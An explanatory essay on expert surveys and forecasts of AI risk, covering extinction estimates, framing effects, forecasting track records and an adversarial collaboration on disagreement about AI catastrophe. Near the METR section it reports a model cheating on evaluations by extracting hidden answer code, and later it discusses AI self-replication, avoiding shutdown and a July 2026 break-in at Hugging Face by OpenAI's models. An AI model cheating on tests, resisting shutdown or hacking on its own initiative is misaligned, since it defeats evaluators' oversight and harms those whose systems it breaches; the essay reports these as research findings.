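The 59 safety leaders gave much higher figures for the worst outcomes. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their average was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical AI researcher's in 2023, and the highest was 95%. One leader put extinction below 10% and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Some of the 25% therefore covers outcomes that other people would not call catastrophes.

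Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked only about extinction. Superforecasters estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause it by 2100, and AI experts estimated 3%.

| Who answered | When | What they judged | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
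| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Experts also expect large benefits. In the spring of 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes more detailed forecasts that the panellists made in June and July. With rapid progress, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. Rich economies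 would be growing at 5% a year by then, up from about 2% now. That is a big change by ordinary standards, but some AI researchers expect much faster growth. The median expert gave only a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

### Why 3% and 25% do not contradict each other

Most AI researchers do not name human extinction as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers to a public archive, surveyed in June and July 2024. The team at University College London (UCL) asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by topic. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal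 technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

This 3% is a share of people, while the safety leaders' 25% is a probability, so the difference between them doesn't mean that one group must be badly wrong. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, but 97 of them worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Only 3% will name existential risk as their main worry, even though all 100 think the risk is 10%.

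The 2023 survey shows a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI problems deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals ranked only seventh by the number of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. Yet the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

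The 3% also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. It counted existential risk separately from worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, and less if the team put some answers in more than one of them. Other worries can also be combined, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

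The two surveys also sampled different kinds of people. Only 51% of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and those who did were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Most of the safety leaders had chosen their careers because they take existential risk seriously. Their 25% doesn't represent the view of AI researchers in general, nor does the UCL figure show that researchers consider the risk negligible.

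### What experts want done

Researchers agree more about some policies than about probabilities. In 2023, 70% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. In the UCL survey, two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

Respondents agreed much less about speed. Grace and colleagues asked them what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed.

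Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, someone could favour slowing the most advanced AI and still want fast progress elsewhere. The difference between the earlier 35% and more than half could therefore reflect the different question as well as any change in opinion.

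The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July 2026, reports that foreign policy experts also disagree about almost everything to do with AI's future, but agree that governments are failing to keep pace with it.

### Who answers and who does not

Most people invited to take these surveys don't respond. About 15% of the researchers contacted by Grace and colleagues took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4%.

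A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. If people skip it because they are busy, those who answer may be typical. The results are biased if people's opinions affect whether they answer, for example if researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond. With a 15% response rate, the other 85% could in principle believe almost anything, so interpreting the results depends on what else is known about them.

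In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the 2023 survey's research team, discusses whether the respondents were unusually worried about AI. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The most useful check is to look at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have joined because they feared AI. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%.

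The team also compared the people who responded with those who did not. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and those who did generally expected less extreme outcomes. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did expected powerful AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction. These biases partly cancel out. There is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure, though some researchers may not have responded because they thought the subject was silly.

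O'Donovan and colleagues did less to correct for this. They did not pay participants and offered the survey only in English, and they acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to respond. Most of their respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations, so their results are less informative about researchers at companies, who see new models first.

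Selection bias matters most in the survey of safety leaders, because people who doubt the danger rarely join the field or attend a summit about it. The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who were already worried.

### How wording changes the answers

The order and format of questions can change experts' forecasts more than several years of progress in AI do. Besides the 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations, Grace and colleagues found a 17-year gap between two formats of the same question, larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still informative because the team used the same wordings both times. Even the longer of the two formats' forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

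In the extinction questions, one group of respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, and its higher median is a framing effect.

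The groups' answers differed less than their medians did. The share of people who answered at least 10% was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few more people choose the higher number. A difference between survey medians of 5% and 10% is therefore weak evidence that opinions differ much.

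The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. Before the 2022 tournament's results came out, its organisers asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction from AI. The median was 5% when people answered as a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers know more mathematics and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that their 5% estimate would stay the same if they were asked the second way.

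Survey organisers can also misread their own results. In one of LEAP's first questions, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that time. The average prediction was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, and used them to argue that most experts rejected the short timelines of AI company leaders.

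A predicted share is not a probability, though, so you can't tell from an expert's answer alone what that expert believes. An expert who is sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid would answer 23%, but sees no chance that most of the panel will call it rapid. Another expert might see a 60% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel would recognise it, and a 40% chance that almost no one would call it rapid. That expert might answer 60%, roughly the average of the possible shares, or 100%, the most likely share.

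After critics pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute changed its report to state that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel.

The descriptions may also have affected the answers. Even the slow one included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, although the instructions allowed them to choose the closest match.

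### Should researchers ask for probabilities at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues think the 2023 survey was mistaken to ask AI researchers for the probability of human extinction, because the question treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that the resulting numbers hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They also note that AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has a particular interest in existential risk.

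AI Impacts replies that even rough guesses are useful. People used to claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true, but the survey showed otherwise. Governments also have to guess how large a technology's benefits and harms will be when they decide to speed it up or regulate it. The guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. Grace does not claim that the numbers are reliable, and thinks they give more reason to study the risks carefully than to act on the exact figures.

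The complaint about hidden variety is the weaker part of the objection. Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the medians, and respondents can show how unsure they are by giving probabilities. The UCL question about a single main worry hides more variety, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 10% chance and one who thinks it is impossible might both write "misinformation".

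O'Donovan and colleagues have a better case when they doubt that researchers have privileged knowledge. An engineer may know exactly how a model works and still have no good basis for choosing between 1% and 10% as the probability of human extinction. The framing effects support this doubt, since people with firm evidence for a number should not change it much when the question changes slightly. The surveys show that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but they can't establish how likely it is.

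### How much is disagreement and how much is doubt

Forecasts may vary widely because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree with each other. Statisticians can measure this uncertainty and disagreement separately using *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose two experts forecast the percentage of working hours in which people will use AI in some future year. Anna thinks 10% and 30% are equally likely, so her mean is 20%. Ben thinks 30% and 50% are equally likely, so his mean is 40%. The variance of each forecast measures that expert's own uncertainty. It is 10 squared, or 100, because both possible values lie 10 points from the expert's mean. The variance between the two means measures the experts' disagreement. It is also 100, because each mean lies 10 points from the joint mean of 30%.

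If we give both experts equal weight, we get four equally likely values, 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%. Two of them are 20 points from the joint mean and two are exactly on it, so the total variance is (400 + 0 + 0 + 400) / 4 = 200. In general:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's means

In this example, half of the total comes from uncertainty and half from disagreement. If Anna and Ben came to agree on a mean of 30% but each stayed as unsure as before, the total would fall only from 200 to 100.

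Murphy and colleagues found almost the same division in LEAP's first three surveys. Each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts made up 51%. These figures are approximate because panellists gave only a few points on their forecasts, so the researchers had to make assumptions about each forecast's shape.

The experts disagreed greatly on some questions. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

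Differences between professions do not explain most of the disagreement. In LEAP, computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar typical forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Choosing a different profession to trust would therefore not remove much of the disagreement, since an economist, for example, is likely to disagree with many other economists.

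These results come from questions with measurable answers, such as how much electricity AI will use, mostly for years up to 2040. Experts may disagree more about humanity's long-run fate. Even the 59 safety leaders, who had much in common, gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

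## How good have expert forecasts about AI been?

Enough time has passed to check many of the experts' shorter-term forecasts, though not their forecasts about 2100. Experts mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve, although some well-known forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Unfortunately, the people who did best on short-term questions disagree about the long-term risks.

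### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The estimates of 0.38% and 3% for human extinction from AI came from this tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the participants did.

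The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed well enfor a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks.

| What AI did better on than expected | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
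|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters had made the same mistake before, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, although about one in fifty of the events that a well-calibrated person gives a 2% chance will happen. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran contests to forecast benchmark scores in 2021 and again for 2023, and AI did better than forecast both times. Reviewers disagree about who did worst. Sarma and colleagues say it was the superforecasters, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says it was the experts.

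Experts underestimated AI progress again at the end of 2025. The LEAP panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved three between them. The improvement was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but AI still reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

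The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, which suggests that they aren't simply cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000.

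The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, since many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules would do worse on a question about a sudden break with the past, and many disagreements about AI are about whether such a break is coming.

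Similarly, a long-term study of politics had already found that experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites that study but gives some reason for optimism about forecasting AI. Although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods.

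### How far one result should move you

If you start with no idea whether the experts or the superforecasters understood AI progress better, you might give each group a 50% chance, which is odds of 1:1. The olympiad result should multiply those odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of about 3.7. The odds are now 3.7:1 in the experts' favour, so the probability that they understood AI progress better is 3.7 / 4.7, or about 79%.

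This calculation assumes that one of the two groups had the right view. Both could be wrong, and someone who had given the gold medal a 50% chance would gain credibility relative to both.

The other three benchmarks favour the experts too. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1, or a probability of more than 98%. But this assumes the results are independent, and they aren't, because all of them depended on how much AI models improved after 2022, and two were about mathematics.

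If everyone had learned in advance how well AI would do on MATH, the superforecasters might have raised their olympiad forecast from 2.3% to 10%, and the experts theirs from 8.6% to 20%. The gold medal would then favour the experts by only 2 to 1, because you would already have learned much of the same thing from the MATH result. Nobody collected such revised forecasts, so the right answer is unknown, but it is probably between 79% and 98%.

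The scoring method also affects how bad a missed forecast looks. The *Brier score*, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the olympiad question, superforecasters score 0.977 squared, or about 0.95, and experts 0.914 squared, or about 0.84. Both scores look terrible, and the gap between them looks modest.

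The *logarithmic score* uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The gap between the groups' scores is the logarithm of 3.7, so this score measures exactly the evidence you would use to update. The choice between the logarithmic and Brier scores matters most for rare events. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.01% chance and one who gave it 1% get almost the same Brier score, although the second forecaster's probability was a hundred times higher.

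### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved by then. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

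About a year later, AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a computer-checked proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI's AI also settled part of a third problem, about the mathematics of particle physics, though MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the rest as open.

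So 10% by 2027 looks much too low, but LEAP's question had stricter terms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute must consider the problem solved. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

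The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* requires publication in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no".

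The answer to the 2030 question is uncertain. A journal would need to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the institute would then have to act quickly. The institute took about seven years to evaluate the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem for which it has awarded a prize. The Riemann proof may take especially long to evaluate, since Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of computer code instead of an ordinary paper. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the proof historic, but said that people still have to understand it and that the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable".

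As a result, someone who gave 1% for 2027 because they thought AI was hopeless at mathematics will score better than someone who gave 60% because they thought AI was about to solve Navier–Stokes. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the institute interviewed, did read the rules, and gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median expert's 10% is too high for the question as written, so perhaps many experts overlooked the two-year rule and were forecasting whether AI would solve a problem by then.

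The experts' written reasons are more informative than their scores here. Many who gave low forecasts cited the two-year rule, and they were right about it. Others argued that these problems need deep new ideas that current AI can't produce, or that AI would need an entirely new design to solve them. Several pointed out that AI had solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on an updated version of those problems. Experts whose forecasts were low because they thought AI lacked the mathematical ability were wrong, even if the Clay Institute doesn't award a prize until 2031.

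People inside the field were surprised too. In June 2025, the Clay Institute's president said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium Prize problems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set its new model to work on all six remaining problems, and announced the first solution a week later. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

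Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came closer. In January 2025, he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. That problem was solved only a few months after the date he suggested, but by a different company. Mayland had treated Hassabis's statement as the most important evidence for his forecast, while most experts with low forecasts ignored it or dismissed it as company talk. They had some reason to, since company leaders often promise too much, but Hassabis also had relevant information that outsiders lacked.

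### The time-horizon forecast

LEAP's panellists also forecast METR's *80% time horizon*, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the record rose from 1.5 hours to 3.1, which was most of the increase the panel expected for the whole year.

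METR released new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

You can't compare "a working week" directly with the panel's 3.4 hours, because it may refer to tasks that AI completes only half the time. In 2025, GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If a 40-hour week is the 50% figure and that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now about seven hours. Another rough method, doubling May's figure every 3.6 months, gives between ten and eleven hours.

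Either way, the panel's forecast was probably too low by a factor of two or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and that may already have happened.

The measurements have become less certain, however. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more than any other public model evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. To forecast this benchmark accurately, forecasters now have to predict how METR will treat cheating as well as how AI will progress.

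### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasts overestimated AI. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by the summer of 2025, but the best score was about 75%. One version of its forecast also predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would have an 80% time horizon of four hours, meaning that it could complete tasks that take people four hours with 80% reliability. In *tdko's Shortform*, a 2025 LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes that August and doubted that any model would be eight times better by December.

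The commenter was right. The record was still an hour and a half in April 2026 and passed three hours only in May, so the four-hour forecast was at least several months too early. This fits the AI Futures Project's later judgement that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in its scenario.

The scenario's forecasts were too early by months, whereas LEAP's experts expected the programming result five years later than it came. But these are a handful of forecasts about benchmarks, where AI has improved especially fast. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, which concerned jobs, was off by much more than a few months. The benchmark forecasts don't justify concluding that everything to do with AI will come sooner than experts think.

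### Does short-run accuracy help with the long run?

The tournament's organisers hoped that the most accurate forecasters would agree about the long run, since their estimates would then deserve more weight. They divided the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

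Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions, since a weak relationship could easily exist without appearing in these data. The organisers had only 38 results to measure skill with, and few were about AI. Most participants were also about equally accurate, which makes any correlation with accuracy hard to find.

But better data would not solve a more basic problem. A result favours one person over another only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose Clara thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction and David thinks the chance is 0.1%. They might still both have given the olympiad gold medal a 30% chance, because Clara's worry is about the goals very capable AI will have and David's confidence is about how well people will control it. The ratio of their probabilities for the medal is then 1, so the result gives you no reason to believe one of them over the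 other, and neither would a hundred other benchmark results on which their forecasts matched.

It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 79% from the olympiad result to extinction. The experts in the tournament gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did. They also predicted more accurately how fast AI would improve. That accuracy should make you take their dates more seriously, but it is relevant to extinction only to the extent that their higher estimates came from expecting faster progress.

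Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) anticipated this difficulty before the tournament, noting in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback about accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Researchers don't know how quickly even ordinary forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion.

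Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by then at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Extinction would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence. Survival would favour the second by only 1.1 to 1, because the first gave it a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. Someone who began with even odds between the two forecasters would end up at 52% for the second.

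More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1. That would be strong evidence about which group had the better timeline, but Clara and David could both have expected a "yes".

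## Why does the disagreement survive long discussion?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade each other about AI risk and largely failed. Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on the arguments, so in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a smaller group and gave them much more time. This group hardly changed their minds either, but their points of disagreement became much clearer.

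### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were "sceptics", who had each put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

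The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous would not count.

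Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

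One sceptic's forecast started at one in 100 million. On a call, the sceptic guessed there was about a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. If you expect to raise a forecast later, you should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the disagreement: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about something more basic than AI.

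### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants thought the sceptics' best points were that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics listed much the same points. They could also explain why the concerned participants were worried, citing fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to hurry.

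Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, though, and a person can list an argument without fully understanding it. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right for a study of 22 people whom the organisers chose partly because they were easy to work with.

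When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%. The groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### How to score a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

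Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. The crux is whether AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down by 2030. Alice gives this a 35% chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it happened. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 15.7%, because the two possibilities have to average out to what she believes now:

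35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7% = 20%

Learning the answer would move Alice's estimate up by 8 points or down by 4.3, an average of 5.6 points, but it would leave her nearly as unsure as before. The researchers measured this with the base-10 logarithmic score, on which 0 is perfect. Alice currently expects to score −0.2173 on the catastrophe question. If she knew the answer to the crux, she would expect to score −0.2128, an improvement of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve her score by the full 0.2173, so the crux gives her only about 2% of what she could possibly learn. This was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

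Two people can learn a lot from a crux without coming to agree more, so the researchers also calculated how much each crux would shrink the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The crux that shrank it most was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives the estimates of a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

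| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then:

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7 points

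So the best crux in the project would be expected to close about one point of the nearly 23-point gap, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35% because they measure it on a logarithmic scale.

Blake and Yael would end up closer only if evaluators didn't find the dangerous abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If evaluators did find them, both would worry more, but Yael's estimate would rise much further.

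### Why the cruxes did so little

The disagreement survives partly because people who think catastrophe is very unlikely must also think they are unlikely to raise their estimate much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The median sceptic would have gone to 1% if evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

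The two groups also had different cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates. A solution to the alignment problem that most experts accepted in principle would have cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not have changed the median sceptic's. Sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether an AI would be caught seeking power. Some popular topics were not cruxes for the typical member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require safety tests.

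People may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might read "an AI avoids being shut down" and picture a machine resisting a government, while a sceptic might picture something that meets the definition only on a technicality. One LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, for example, could not tell whether an AI would satisfy the METR question by keeping spare copies of itself with several cloud companies, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centres.

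Finally, people may not know what would change their minds. The concerned group was asked how likely existential catastrophe would be after two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17%, lower than their starting estimate, when they spent about an hour. Most concerned participants also said that new AI policies would not affect their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were paying attention.

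### Which cruxes have been settled

One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem, or an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list. AI has now done this at least twice, with Navier–Stokes and with the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers formally decides this question, so unlike LEAP's, it does not have to wait for the Clay Institute.

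The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%, so the sceptics forecast it better. But it was a poor crux. It had no value as a crux for the median sceptic, and the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. By the participants' own forecasts, the result should hardly affect their disagreement.

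The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is relevant to two more cruxes but doesn't settle either by itself. The first is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power. Hacking on its own initiative counts as seeking power, but the crux also depends on how the developer responds. The second, the METR crux, requires evaluators to find all three abilities, and hacking into one company doesn't show that a model can copy itself and stay running. Most of the project's questions remain open until 2030.

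### How much of the dispute is about speed

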